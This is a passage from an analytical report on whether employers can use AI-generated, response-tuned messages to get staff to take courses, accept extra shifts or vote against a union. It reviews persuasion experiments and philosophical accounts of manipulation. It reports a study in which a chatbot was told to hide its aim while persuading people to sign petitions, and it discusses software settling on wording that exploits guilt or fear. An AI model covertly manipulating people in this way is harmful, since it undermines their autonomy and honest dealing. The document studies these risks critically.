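Most of this research measures opinions, while the employer in Cases A and B wants people to do something. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested action directly in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants chatted with a model for about seven minutes on average. In the main groups, the model tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. The researchers told it not to reveal this aim. To sign, participants had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. The control group chatted about a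 neutral topic such as recycling.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 percentage points in the second. They also led participants to give the organization about 8 pence more from their bonus in the first experiment, and made them 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a small charity payment to it in the second.

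In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, a strategy's effect on opinions was a poor predictor of its effect on signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at raising support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, increasing the signing rate by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments increased it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points.

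The researchers conclude that effects on opinion and on action are uncorrelated, based on correlations close to zero in both experiments. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the second correlation, 0.18, comes from only eight strategies, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The reversal in the ranking of the facts strategy is more convincing, because each strategy was tried on about 1,000 people.

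The chats seem to have changed some people's minds and pushed others to act on a view they already held. In a further analysis, opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did.

### What this implies for tuning

Few employees object to a safety course, so the main task in Case A is getting them to take it. The petition results suggest that a reminder with the question "Which day this week will you do it?" would work better than one with more facts about accidents. The same probably holds in Case B for employees who would like the extra money but haven't got round to replying. In Case C, management would have to change the minds of union supporters and also get opponents of the union to vote. Facts have often worked well for changing minds.

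The results also suggest that an employer who picks a message because surveyed employees found it convincing may pick the wrong one for filling shifts. The employer can avoid this in Cases A and B by tuning messages on the action itself, but the secret ballot rules that out in Case C.

Tailoring messages with personal data seems to make them only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested three methods: giving the model each person's starting opinion and reasons, training it on nine more facts such as age and party, and supplying all of this to the model that picked the best draft. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Argyle and colleagues found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

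Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different messages. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers dispute how far that is true, although most still think tailoring works. The small gain in the British experiments suggests that an argument that persuades one group usually persuades the others too.

Personalization raised the effect of the conversations by about 5%. If the same proportion held for shift invitations, and a good generic message raised the acceptance rate by 2 percentage points, tailoring would add another 0.1 points, or ten more acceptances for every 10,000 invitations. The firm would be collecting data about employees' children and finances for a gain it could not measure, because detecting it would take more than 1.6 million employees per version by the formula in the previous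 section.

Personal data can still be useful to an employer. The experiments used it to tailor arguments, but an employer can also use it to decide whom to contact and when. Since the petition chats worked mostly on people who already agreed, knowing who is nearly willing to take a shift could help more than tailoring the message. An employer also has years of responses from the same people, which none of these experiments had.

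The biggest gains came from steps that need no personal data, such as using a better model, giving it a good prompt and letting people reply to it. Similarly, nearly all the improvement in Song and colleagues' trial of exercise messages came from the language model's writing. An employer could therefore delete most of its data about its staff and still send persuasive messages. Limits on data would do little to prevent this, though they would make it harder to single out the employees most likely to give in.

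### Warnings and labels

The most direct test of a protection is *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* by Orchinik and Rand (2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans chatted with a model instructed to change their view on a political issue. Some first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

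Without a warning, people's views moved by an average of 8.4 points, though this figure is uncertain because the change varied a lot from issue to issue. The warning cut the change by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), and this relative reduction is the more reliable number. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which way the model would argue gave no clear extra protection. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

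About half the effect remained despite the warning. The warning came immediately before a single conversation, and Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it would still work by the fiftieth message. In a workplace, the obvious party to issue it is the employer, which wants the messages to work, but a works council or union could do so instead. A warning may also weaken messages that benefit employees, so that fewer employees finish a safety course, for example. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge this general problem and call for ways to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical of everything.

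A label that says only "written with AI" is a weaker measure, because readers learn who wrote the message but not its purpose. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants knew that they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and their views still shifted, so knowing about the AI doesn't remove the effect. None of these experiments measured how much a label reduces the effect, which would require sending the same message with and without one. Cardon and Coman found that AI writing lowered readers' trust in the sender, but people may trust a sender less and still agree to the request. It is therefore uncertain how much a legal duty to disclose AI would protect employees.

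### Paid volunteers and a sender without power

Nearly all the participants in these studies were paid volunteers from online panels. They had agreed to read or chat for several minutes, which people seldom do with unsolicited political messages. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to AI persuasion outside a survey may be getting people's attention, and that technique may matter less. Vargiu and Nai add that real voters hear competing messages and can ignore any of them.

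Some of this applies less to employers, because staff can't easily avoid their messages. Employees are still likely to skim an email that a paid participant would have read to the end, so the 6-point effect of a 200-word message is probably too high an estimate for ordinary staff communication.

The actions and topics also differ from those at work. Signing a petition takes a minute, while working a weekend shift takes a day. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues say the actions they measured required relatively little of people and that their results may not extend to higher stakes. Views on tax or immigration are a poor guide to how someone will respond to a message about their own pay, which they know first-hand and have a strong interest in.

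The chatbots in these experiments also had no power over the people they talked to. Participants could disagree with the model or close the window, and nobody they depended on would know. An employee who hears the same argument from a manager may discount it because the manager obviously wants the shift filled or the union defeated, or may go along with it out of caution. Neither reaction could occur in these experiments, so they cannot separate the two.

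## Does it work on employees?

Researchers have tested messages on workers far less often than on the public, and most experiments on workers test only one component of AI-optimized persuasion, such as AI-generated wording or a timed reminder. In *Do Nudges Work In Organisations?*, Decrinis (2022) noted that relatively little was known about nudging at work, even though managers had adopted the idea from public policy.

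### AI-written staff email

*Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 121 employees at six companies. Each employee sent work emails under three conditions: written unaided, rewritten by GPT-5 in a playful tone, and rewritten by GPT-5 in a professional tone. Because everyone tried every condition (a crossover design), differences between chatty and terse people largely cancel out. The employees sent 16,880 emails, about 140 each.

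Playful AI rewriting made the emails more positive in tone, and professional rewriting made them less positive. Neither directly affected how many recipients opened the emails, how many replied or how quickly they did so. With each step up in positivity over the sender's usual emails, the odds that an email was opened were 2.05 times as high and the odds of a reply were 3.32 times as high. Ben-Zion and Lazebnik conclude that AI editing affects recipients indirectly, by changing the tone.

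The evidence for this indirect route is weak, because the researchers randomized the rewriting and not the tone. People tend to write cheerfully when they have good news or are writing to a colleague they like, and that colleague would probably have answered anyway. The result for opening is especially doubtful, since a recipient sees at most an email's subject line and a preview before opening it. The indirect effect would also be small. If the odds ratio for replies refers to one unit on the researchers' tone scale, playful rewriting raised the odds of a reply by about 8%. If 30 in 100 emails would otherwise have got a reply, that adds fewer than two replies.

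The senders in that trial were ordinary employees writing about their own work. When the sender is a boss, using AI seems to reduce trust somewhat. Cardon and Coman surveyed people about a supervisor's congratulatory email. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, 83% considered the supervisor sincere when AI had helped only a little, compared with 40% to 52% when it had helped a lot. The share who found the message professional fell from 95% to between 69% and 73%. Respondents were more lenient about their own use of AI, rating it about the same however much it had helped.

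Cardon and Coman told respondents how much AI had contributed, which an employer need not do. The university reports that employees can often detect AI-written text, but the survey can't show this because it revealed the AI's share. Respondents also only gave opinions about one message and did not have to act on it.

A congratulation is valuable mainly because someone took the trouble to write it, so AI probably harms this kind of message most. The university advises managers to use AI for meeting reminders and factual announcements, but very little for praise or motivation. Case A's safety reminders fit that advice. So does the bare statement of hours and pay in Case B, but the appeal about short-handed teammates works only if readers believe that the manager cares about the team. If they stop believing it, they may respond less favorably to the manager's next request, which would not be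 detected by software that counts acceptances of this one.

### Prompts from employers

It is unclear how well employers' own nudges work. Researchers who tried one on truck drivers at a German logistics company wrote in an LSE blog post that earlier studies had given no clear answer on whether nudges without financial incentives improve performance at work.

Many such trials are too small to compare messages. In *Sustainable behaviour at work*, Decrinis and Reisch tested emotional, normative and gain framings, partly through reminder emails, on 170 employees of a German car company who were choosing company cars. An equal split among the three framings would have put about 57 people in each group. By the sample-size formula for A/B tests, groups of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 25 percentage points or more between two framings.

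The largest trial at a real employer involved prompts to managers. Haunstrup reports in a doctoral dissertation on an experiment with 226 managers and about 4,500 employees at job centres in 34 Danish municipalities. Two groups of managers received two days of leadership training and a tool to help them hold development talks with their staff. One group received PDF forms, and the other received software that invited employees to prepare for the talk, told managers when employees had prepared, and reminded both of deadlines. A control group received neither the training nor a tool until the experiment was over.

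Eight months after the training, employees rated how well their managers developed and shared a vision for the organization. On a five-point scale, managers with the PDF forms scored 0.31 points (0.34 standard deviations) higher than the control group, and managers with the software scored 0.33 points (0.35 standard deviations) higher. Most evidence on AI persuasion covers a month at most, so it is encouraging that the effect was still visible after eight months.

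But the automated reminders added only 0.02 points, which Haunstrup could not distinguish from zero. The comparison may understate their value, because managers with the PDF forms could set reminders in their own calendars. The experiment also had no group that received the training alone, so it can't show how much either tool contributed. Langagergaard's *Research article*, on the website of the company Evovia, presents the results as evidence that nudges make training more effective and identifies Haunstrup as the company's chief executive. An independent team should repeat the experiment before an employer relies on it.

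### A benefits agency's emails

The biggest test of messages to people who depend on the sender comes from unemployment policy. *Motivating Job Seekers* (Cockx, Egebark and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run with the Swedish Public Employment Service, of 200,720 newly unemployed people. The agency checks whether jobseekers are looking for work and can report them to the funds that pay their benefits, so jobseekers, like employees, have reason to care what it thinks of them.

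Half the jobseekers were in a control group. The others received up to six monthly emails of 120 to 160 words, either all supportive or all controlling. The supportive emails used words like "can" and "choose", expressed confidence in the reader and acknowledged that rejection is discouraging. The controlling emails used "must" and "obliged" and warned of sanctions. People wrote and pretested both sets, and neither changed in response to results.

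In the two cohorts with available data, recipients opened 72% of the emails. Both the controlling and the supportive emails made people more likely to file the monthly job-search report the agency requires. In the control group, 58.9% filed the first report. The controlling emails raised this by 2.3 percentage points and the supportive ones by 2.0. Over six months, the gains averaged 1.1 and 0.8 points.

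Neither kind of email helped people find work. Within seven months, 63% of the control group had left unemployment, and the emails made no difference to the rate. People who received supportive emails sent slightly fewer job applications, about 0.09 fewer a month against an average of 8.3, and were 0.4 percentage points less likely to have left unemployment within a year.

Cockx and colleagues call this backfiring, a strong word for the evidence. They chose two main outcomes in advance, applications over months two to seven and leaving unemployment within seven months, and neither changed significantly at the usual 5% level. The case for backfiring rests on secondary measures and subgroups. The supportive emails appear to have reduced job finding among men, and the controlling ones among people who had said at the start that they were motivated from within. That second subgroup comes from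 a survey that only 11% of those invited answered. It is safer to conclude that the emails did no good beyond the paperwork.

The paperwork result is encouraging for Case A because a safety course also has a deadline and a clear first step. If the controlling emails worked as well here as they did on the first report, a reminder to 1,000 overdue employees would get about 23 more of them to finish on time.

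The trial also shows how an employer who tunes messages can choose the wrong measure. Recipients opened 72.1% of the controlling emails and 70.0% of the supportive ones. They clicked on links in 10.9% of the controlling emails they opened and 8.9% of the supportive ones. The controlling emails also had the larger effect on early reports. Software tuned on any of these measures would have moved towards the controlling emails, which threatened people but did nothing for the agency's real goal. The agency could learn this only by following people for months and comparing them with a group that received no emails.

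### Five rounds of personal messages

None of these trials adapted its messages to each person's results. The closest test of repeated tuning, *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), did so with 233 students in university dormitories in Beijing. After a four-week baseline, a chatbot on the messaging app WeChat sent each student a weekly message for five weeks. One group got a text report on their electricity and hot-water use, a second got the same report as an image, and a third got the image plus personal advice from a language model.

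Each week the program received the student's latest consumption, background and attitudes, along with earlier advice and any comments on it. It searched a library drawn from 3,219 public documents for suitable tips and generated others itself. The model then wrote a suggestion, described an everyday situation for carrying it out and expressed the likely saving in familiar terms. A researcher checked all the suggestions for safety before they went out.

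Students who received personal advice used 32.4% less electricity than in the baseline period, compared with 14.1% less for the text group and 16.0% less for the image group. Their rooms used 2.03 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with 2.58 in the text group. The hot-water results were weaker. The advice group saved 14.1% and the text group 4.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.087). The image group saved 11.5%, almost as much as the advice group.

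These effects on electricity are large for a few messages, and much larger than anything in the Swedish trial. But the advice did not keep getting more effective as the model learned more about the students. Li and colleagues report the electricity advantage over the text group as a running average, which was 8.4 percentage points after the first week, 18.3 after the second and between 17.9 and 19.3 from then on. If the weeks count equally, the advantage was about 28 points in the second week alone and averaged 18 to 20 over the remaining three. Students who rated the messages still found the last ones more accurate and more satisfying than those in the middle of the trial.

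The trial can't show how much the adaptation mattered, because the comparison groups got no advice at all. A fixed list of tips might have produced much of the gain. Testing that would take a fourth group whose advice stayed the same after the first week. The program gave the model each student's history and had it write the advice, rather than sending competing versions and keeping the most effective one, as a bandit algorithm does.

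There are other reasons for caution. Students reported their own meter readings, although checks found few errors, and the electricity analysis covers only 169 of the 233 students because the researchers removed those with too many missing or unusable entries. The participants were paid volunteers, and few students would object to saving electricity. Li and colleagues estimate that the advice worked best on those who already cared most about the environment. Similarly, in the petition experiments on the public, chats got signatures mainly from people who already agreed. An employer could expect something similar from safety reminders, but the trial is a poor guide to whether employees would agree to work on a Saturday.

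### Does the sender's power help?

People seem more likely to pay attention to a sender who has power over them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that getting attention is the main obstacle to AI persuasion outside a survey. Cockx and colleagues compared their open rate with those of earlier email trials with jobseekers. When a public employment service sent the emails, open rates were usually 54% to 68%, although one trial's was 37%. Rates were 32% to 48% when researchers sent the emails, and 30% to 49% when providers of optional services did. The trials also differed in setting and message, so the sender explains only some of the gap. People also open an agency's emails because they may contain something they need, and staff open an employer's emails for the same reason.

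It is harder to establish whether power makes people do what a message asks. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed American workers and managers about employers who urge staff to support candidates or policies, and reported in *Politics at Work* (2018) that about one in four employees had received such messages. The messages seemed to work better when they warned of job losses and when the employer could more easily observe workers' political behaviour. Both findings suggest that fear, or at least caution, is part of the effect.

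That evidence is largely self-reported. Employees may not admit, or even know, that a boss's message influenced them, and employers may contact those they expect to agree. Still, it is the closest evidence for Case C, where management also takes sides in a vote and may warn about what a union would do to jobs. The later section on union campaigns covers the law on such warnings, which is strict, and experiments on views of unions.

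A sender's power can also change how people read a message. Cockx and colleagues suggest that men in their trial took the supportive emails as a sign that a strict agency had relaxed its checks, and so searched a little less. Sweden has the fifth-strictest job-search rules of the 38 countries in an OECD comparison, so a friendly tone from the agency would have been unusual. An earlier brochure for jobseekers that also acknowledged the frustration of rejection had modest positive effects on employment, but it came from a research team. The trials differ in too many other ways to attribute the different results to the sender alone. For example, the brochure also gave information about how to search.

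If the Swedish explanation is right, an employer known for tracking refusals would get fewer acceptances by writing "no pressure, only if it suits you", because some employees would believe it and stay home. That is good for those employees, but software that optimizes for acceptances would drop the phrase.

A threatening tone can also do harm. In IZA World of Labor's *Motivating job seekers takes more than an email* (2026), the Swedish researchers propose that already motivated people may have felt distrusted when they read about monitoring and sanctions. An experienced nurse or engineer who receives a third reminder about "expected flexibility" might react the same way, although the estimate for jobseekers is small and comes from the survey that few people answered.

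*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 382 players of the video game Minecraft worked for a manager who rated them after each of three ten-minute rounds. They had to make an iron pickaxe, and earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents a round for a rating of beginner, intermediate or advanced. The manager was a person, a person who saw an AI's recommendation, or one of two AI systems. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that followed rules written by people paid 18 cents, about 40% less, and an AI that had learned from crowdworkers' ratings of game videos paid 11 cents.

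Workers managed by the rule-based AI felt as fairly treated as those managed by humans, and the researchers found no credible drop in motivation. Workers who got a lower rating from a human manager than they had given themselves felt much less fairly treated than the others, but this difference was smaller under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues think people take a low rating from a machine less personally because they don't attribute disrespect to the machine. The harsher AI, however, lowered both perceived fairness and motivation.

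The 40% cut cost the average worker about 33 cents over the whole session, which was only 4% of total pay because everyone also received a fixed $7.80 for taking part. The finding on motivation is less certain than it looks. The estimated change was −0.07, but the confidence interval ran from −0.20 to 0.05, which includes the −0.14 that the researchers counted as a real drop under the harsher AI. Motivation here means workers' answers to four questions, the session lasted about 40 minutes, and workers could not talk to each other or to the manager.

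The experiment tested AI ratings and pay, not persuasive messages. It is relevant to messages because employees' anger is one thing that keeps an employer from asking too much. If requests that come openly from software provoke less anger, an employer could send more of them before anyone objected. Cardon and Coman found that readers held it against supervisors when they signed AI-written messages. An employer might therefore meet less resistance by sending weekend invitations from "the scheduling assistant" than from a named manager, but would lose the manager's personal influence. Nobody has tested this trade-off directly.

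### The missing experiment

No published study has tested whether an employer can win over its staff on a contested matter with AI messages tuned on their responses, and the existing trials each lack part of that setup. Li and colleagues adapted their messages but had no power over the students. The Swedish agency had power over its recipients but sent fixed emails written by people. Ben-Zion and Lazebnik studied real staff email, but nobody in their trial was trying to win a dispute.

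Case B could supply such a study. Researchers could randomly assign employees to a fixed, human-written invitation or to messages that the software keeps tuning. They could also randomly vary whether the manager sees who declines, with an outside body sending all the invitations and keeping half the refusals secret. Employees would need to know which rule applied to them. Suppose the shares who accept came out like this:

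| | Manager can't see refusals | Manager can see refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed invitation | 10% | 14% |
| Tuned invitations | 12% | 20% |

Tuning adds 2 points when refusals are secret and 6 points when the manager can see them. The 2 points are a fair measure of how much the messages themselves improved. The other 4 would be the part of tuning's effect that depends on the employer's power, perhaps because the software found the wording that made people most nervous about declining. An employer who ran an ordinary A/B test only in the right-hand column would attribute all 6 points to better writing.

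Using the same conventions as for an A/B test, this experiment would need about 2,300 employees in each of its four groups to detect that 4-point difference. Together, the groups would include nearly everyone at the example firm. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about four times as many people. Employees also talk to each other, so those whose refusals were secret might still worry after hearing about colleagues whose refusals weren't. Assigning whole sites to a condition would reduce that problem but require even more employees.

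Acceptance alone would be a poor result to report, so the researchers should also record cancellations, sick days after the extra shifts, resignations and responses to later requests. Someone other than the employer should survey employees anonymously about whether they regret accepting and whether they thought a refusal would count against them. The gains in Li and colleagues' study levelled off within weeks, but a loss of trust could take longer to appear, so the trial should run for months. It should also include a control group that gets only a plain list of open shifts.

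Case C is harder still because the ballot is secret, so researchers would have to randomize whole workplaces and compare the share voting for the union. If that share has a standard deviation of 20 points across workplaces, detecting a 5-point shift would take about 250 workplaces with tuned messages and 250 with ordinary ones. All of them would have to be holding elections, and no single employer could supply that many.

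## Where does persuasion end and manipulation begin?

An experiment could measure how many extra shifts a tuned message fills, but it could not settle whether the employer was entitled to use the message. That depends partly on whether the message is manipulative, and philosophers disagree about what makes a message manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of how to identify manipulation from that of when and why it is wrong. Most philosophers think manipulation can sometimes be justified, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. An employer can therefore admit that a message is manipulative without admitting that it is wrong, but does owe employees a justification.

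Case B is a good test of the competing accounts because its three invitations contain the same request. One gives the hours and pay, another mentions short-handed teammates, and the third compares this month's earnings with last month's.

### Five tests for manipulation

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch developed this idea in a 2010 essay on nudges, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* In one of their examples, an employer who sets up a voluntary retirement plan gives her staff a new option and lets them decide whether to take it. If she instead designs a scheme that uses their known weaknesses in decision-making to get them to save more, they keep the same options but feel a push towards one of them. Hausman and Welch say this push leaves people's freedom almost intact but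 reduces their autonomy, meaning their control over their own evaluations and deliberation.

Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland, adds that a manipulator not only uses an underhand method but also tries to control what the other person does. Someone who sets up an opt-out pension and is happy for people with good reasons to leave it is not trying to control anyone. Wilkinson also shows that the same words can influence people in different ways. When a water bill in New Zealand compares a household's use with the average, some people may cut back to conform, but Wilkinson took the figure as evidence of a leak, found it and fixed it.

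Software that maximizes acceptances always pushes people toward saying yes, so it meets the intent condition for manipulation, and whether it manipulates them depends on its method. An employer could avoid meeting that condition by optimizing the software for the share of people who reply, whether they say yes or no.

This account is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as going around reason. Read strictly, the phrase covers hypnosis and subliminal messages but misses guilt trips and nagging, which people do think about. If it covers every non-rational influence, the account also counts dressing smartly for a job interview as manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out.

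Robert Noggle proposed a different test in 1996. On his view, manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The message about teammates passes if Saturday's team really will be short-staffed and the reader feels a reasonable amount of concern. It fails if it makes a junior employee feel personally responsible for a staffing problem that managers should have solved. The earnings message directs attention to last month's total, which is an arbitrary benchmark for anyone who doesn't budget that way.

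Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether a state of mind is faulty. In Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to produce a state of mind that the manipulator considers faulty. Others use objective standards. The difference is small when a person writes the message but large when software selects it. If a bandit algorithm settles on wording that makes people feel excessively guilty, people at the firm may never have considered the guilt excessive, and the software makes no such judgment. On the 1996 version, there may then be no manipulator. Objective standards avoid this problem, but someone still has to judge how much guilt is warranted.

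Noggle's test also has difficulty with pressure, since someone who gives in to nagging may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. In 2025 Noggle answered with the Mistake Account, according to which pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. This would cover an employee who accepts the sixth invitation while still thinking a weekend at home would be better, but not obviously one who calmly decides that giving up a Saturday is worth it to stay on good terms with the manager.

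*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) points out that such a definition must specify what is hidden, which could be the message's aim, the psychological mechanism or how the message was produced.

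In Case B the aim is obvious, and a careful reader may notice that the earnings message relies on the disappointment of falling short. But a parent who receives it can't easily find out that the software chose it because other parents had responded to it. A hidden production process isn't enough to make a message manipulative, because then every undisclosed AI-written email would be manipulative, including an accurate notice about payslips. If the sender must also exploit a weakness, the payslip notice doesn't count as manipulation, but the earnings message still can.

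Some manipulation is open, however. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels, though she may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to stay hidden, whether an act was manipulative would depend on how alert the victim was, and the natural remedy would be to educate victims rather than restrain manipulators. Education would probably not be enough, since Orchinik and Rand's warning removed only part of a chatbot's effect. An employer could tell its staff everything about its software, pass the hidden-influence test and still keep much of the effect.

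Cass Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. How much reflection is sufficient depends on the decision. Warning a driver about a crash or reminding someone that a bill is due isn't manipulative. Giving people facts usually isn't either, although Sunstein makes an exception for disclosures that focus attention on one true feature and make it seem more important than it is.

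Sunstein adds that the mark of manipulation is often a justified sense of betrayal afterwards. Employers can therefore test a message by imagining how staff would react if they learned how the software chose it. An employee who got a reminder at ten o'clock because they usually open email then probably wouldn't mind, but a parent who got the earnings message because the firm had looked up the dependants on their health plan would probably feel betrayed.

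Klenk's objection to Sunstein is that people often have good reasons for responding without reflection, so failing to prompt reflection can be harmless. Klenk looks at how the influencer chose the method, and defines manipulative action with two conditions:

- M wants S to do, think or feel something, b, by means of some method, m.
- M disregards whether m reveals to S any reasons S may have for b.

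On what Klenk now calls the indifference view, a manipulator would have used the same method even if it had shown the other person no reasons. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a politician who finds that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins, but doesn't care about the environment. Klenk counts this as manipulation even though the voters accepted good arguments. Manipulation in this sense is not wrong by definition, and Klenk suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents influence young children who can't yet grasp the reasons.

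### The defence of nudges

Defenders of nudges make three main arguments that employers can also use. First, some presentation is unavoidable, since a canteen has to put something at eye level and a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) report in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that Thaler and Sunstein consider opposition to nudges a "literal non-starter" because the setting always influences people. Second, people remain free to choose. Sunstein (2015) argues in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that they therefore keep their full agency, which they always exercise within some arrangement of options. Third, many nudges simply inform people, as in Wilkinson's example of a rule that makes credit card companies state clearly what customers pay in fees and interest.

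Some influence from the way choices are presented is unavoidable, but that doesn't by itself justify deliberate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. That doesn't excuse a passenger on the way to a job interview who deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Hausman and Welch accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it, but they still see calculated shaping as one person imposing their will on another.

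A/B testing shows the difference between wording that happens to influence employees and wording chosen because it does. In the first round, chance decides which version an employee gets, so no one has picked it to sway that employee. Once the software favours the winning version, employees get that wording because of its effect. The employer could have stopped after the first round or used the plainest version throughout. A canteen manager has to put the food somewhere, and its position will affect what people choose, but an employer doesn't have to send a message on Thursday evening about last month's earnings.

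Freedom to refuse is a stronger defence, since an employee can delete an email. But Wilkinson thinks that manipulation is in one way worse than coercion, because people who face a tax or a law can still decide for themselves how to respond, while people who have been manipulated have lost some control over that decision. Hausman and Welch, quoted by Gingerich (2015), say that attempts to undermine someone's control over their own deliberation are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty in the broad sense as open coercion. That comparison may suit an effective subliminal message, but the experiments on single messages suggest that it is exaggerated for most workplace email.

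The defence that nudges inform people works well for the invitation that states the hours and pay, but less well for a message made of selected facts, because the selection can steer people even when every fact is accurate.

Thaler and Sunstein also meant nudges to help people choose better by their own standards, but this part of the defence is harder to apply to employers. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, questions it even for well-meaning planners. A better choice is supposed to be the one people would prefer if they corrected their mistakes, but behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. If an employee has no settled view of what a free Saturday is worth, an employer who claims to help them choose what they "really" want is guessing, and benefits from concluding that they want to work.

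Sunstein accepts that manipulation becomes more objectionable as the manipulator's motives become more self-interested, so the defence of nudges applies best to Case A, where employees gain from a safer workplace. Wilkinson would also allow a little manipulation for a large enough benefit, and gives the example of dashed lines painted on a road to make drivers feel they are going faster than they are, so that they slow down.

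### Nudges that keep changing

The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in 2017 that data-driven nudges, which she called hypernudges, differ in kind from earlier nudges. According to Simion's *Hypernudging and Predictive Design* (2025), a classical nudge is fixed and visible, while a hypernudge is continually updated using feedback on the person it targets and is hard to detect, and therefore hard to contest.

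An employee who dislikes how the canteen puts the salad first can photograph the buffet, show it to colleagues and complain to the manager, who can't deny the arrangement. But an employee who dislikes the earnings message in Case B may find that a colleague got a different one, and that neither version is still in use a week later. Unless the firm kept a log, it may not know which versions it sent to whom.

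An employee's refusal can also help the employer design its next attempt, because the software can use a declined invitation as data for choosing a different appeal. A salad placed as a nudge stays where it is when someone walks past it.

These are good arguments, but it is less certain that they show a difference in kind. Good salespeople remember what a customer turned down and try something else, and good teachers do the same when a pupil doesn't follow an explanation. Personalization also added little in the British political experiments, and the benefit of personal advice soon levelled off in the Beijing dormitories. Simion's broader claim, that hypernudging gradually replaces reflection with alignment, rests on examples such as news feeds and navigation apps rather than on measurements of how people reason.

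But Yeung's point about contestability doesn't depend on large effects, because even a weak message is hard to challenge if nobody can see it. An employer could fix most of this problem by publishing every version, with a note of who gets which and why, so that any employee could compare them. Publication wouldn't stop the firm from using an employee's refusals to choose the next message to that employee. To prevent that, the firm would have to learn only from group averages.

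### Is tuning itself manipulative?

Yeung's argument concerns messages that adapt to individuals. A more sweeping argument covers any message that an employer picks by counting responses, even if everyone gets the same one:

1. The software keeps the message that gets the most acceptances.
2. Whether the message is true, or gives employees good reasons, therefore plays no part in the choice.
3. Choosing an influence without regard to whether it shows people their reasons is manipulation.

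The last account is from Klenk (2024), whose *Rethinking Manipulation* applies it to the YouTube algorithm that picks the next video. The algorithm's function is to keep people watching, and it doesn't choose videos in order to show them reasons to watch. A bandit algorithm that fills weekend shifts looks much the same. Klenk also doesn't require anyone at the firm to have bad intentions, so the account fits software better than Noggle's 1996 version.

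An obvious objection is that honest people also choose words that work. A doctor may say "one in twenty" after learning that patients understand it better than "5%". Hausman and Welch admit that even careful arguments may succeed because of "the softness of our smile" or an air of authority, but they think offering facts and valid arguments still differs greatly in aim from trying to take advantage of someone's inattention or aversion to losses. Klenk agrees that wanting to be effective is not a problem in itself, but objects to not caring how the effect is achieved.

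The doctor selects messages for how well patients understand them. An employer could do the same by testing whether recipients can say what the shift pays, when it ends and whether they are free to decline. The software would then choose messages for how clearly they convey reasons, and the second step of the argument would be false. Most employers won't do this, because helping employees understand an offer doesn't fill shifts. But the possibility shows that the fault lies in the measure the employer picks, not in the testing.

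An employer that selects messages by counting acceptances can still limit what the software may choose from. A person could review every draft first and remove any that is false, irrelevant or likely to cause unwarranted guilt, leaving the software to pick the best performer among the rest. The firm would not then have used the winning message if it had given employees no reasons, because the reviewer would have removed it. The reviewer's concern for reasons made the message eligible, though the software chose it for its effectiveness. Klenk suggests comparing the chosen method with the one that someone aiming to reveal reasons would have picked, but hasn't settled how to apply that comparison. Review seems enough to escape the charge of indifference to reasons if the employer sometimes gives up acceptances because of it. A firm could show this by keeping a record of rejected drafts that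 were likely to win.

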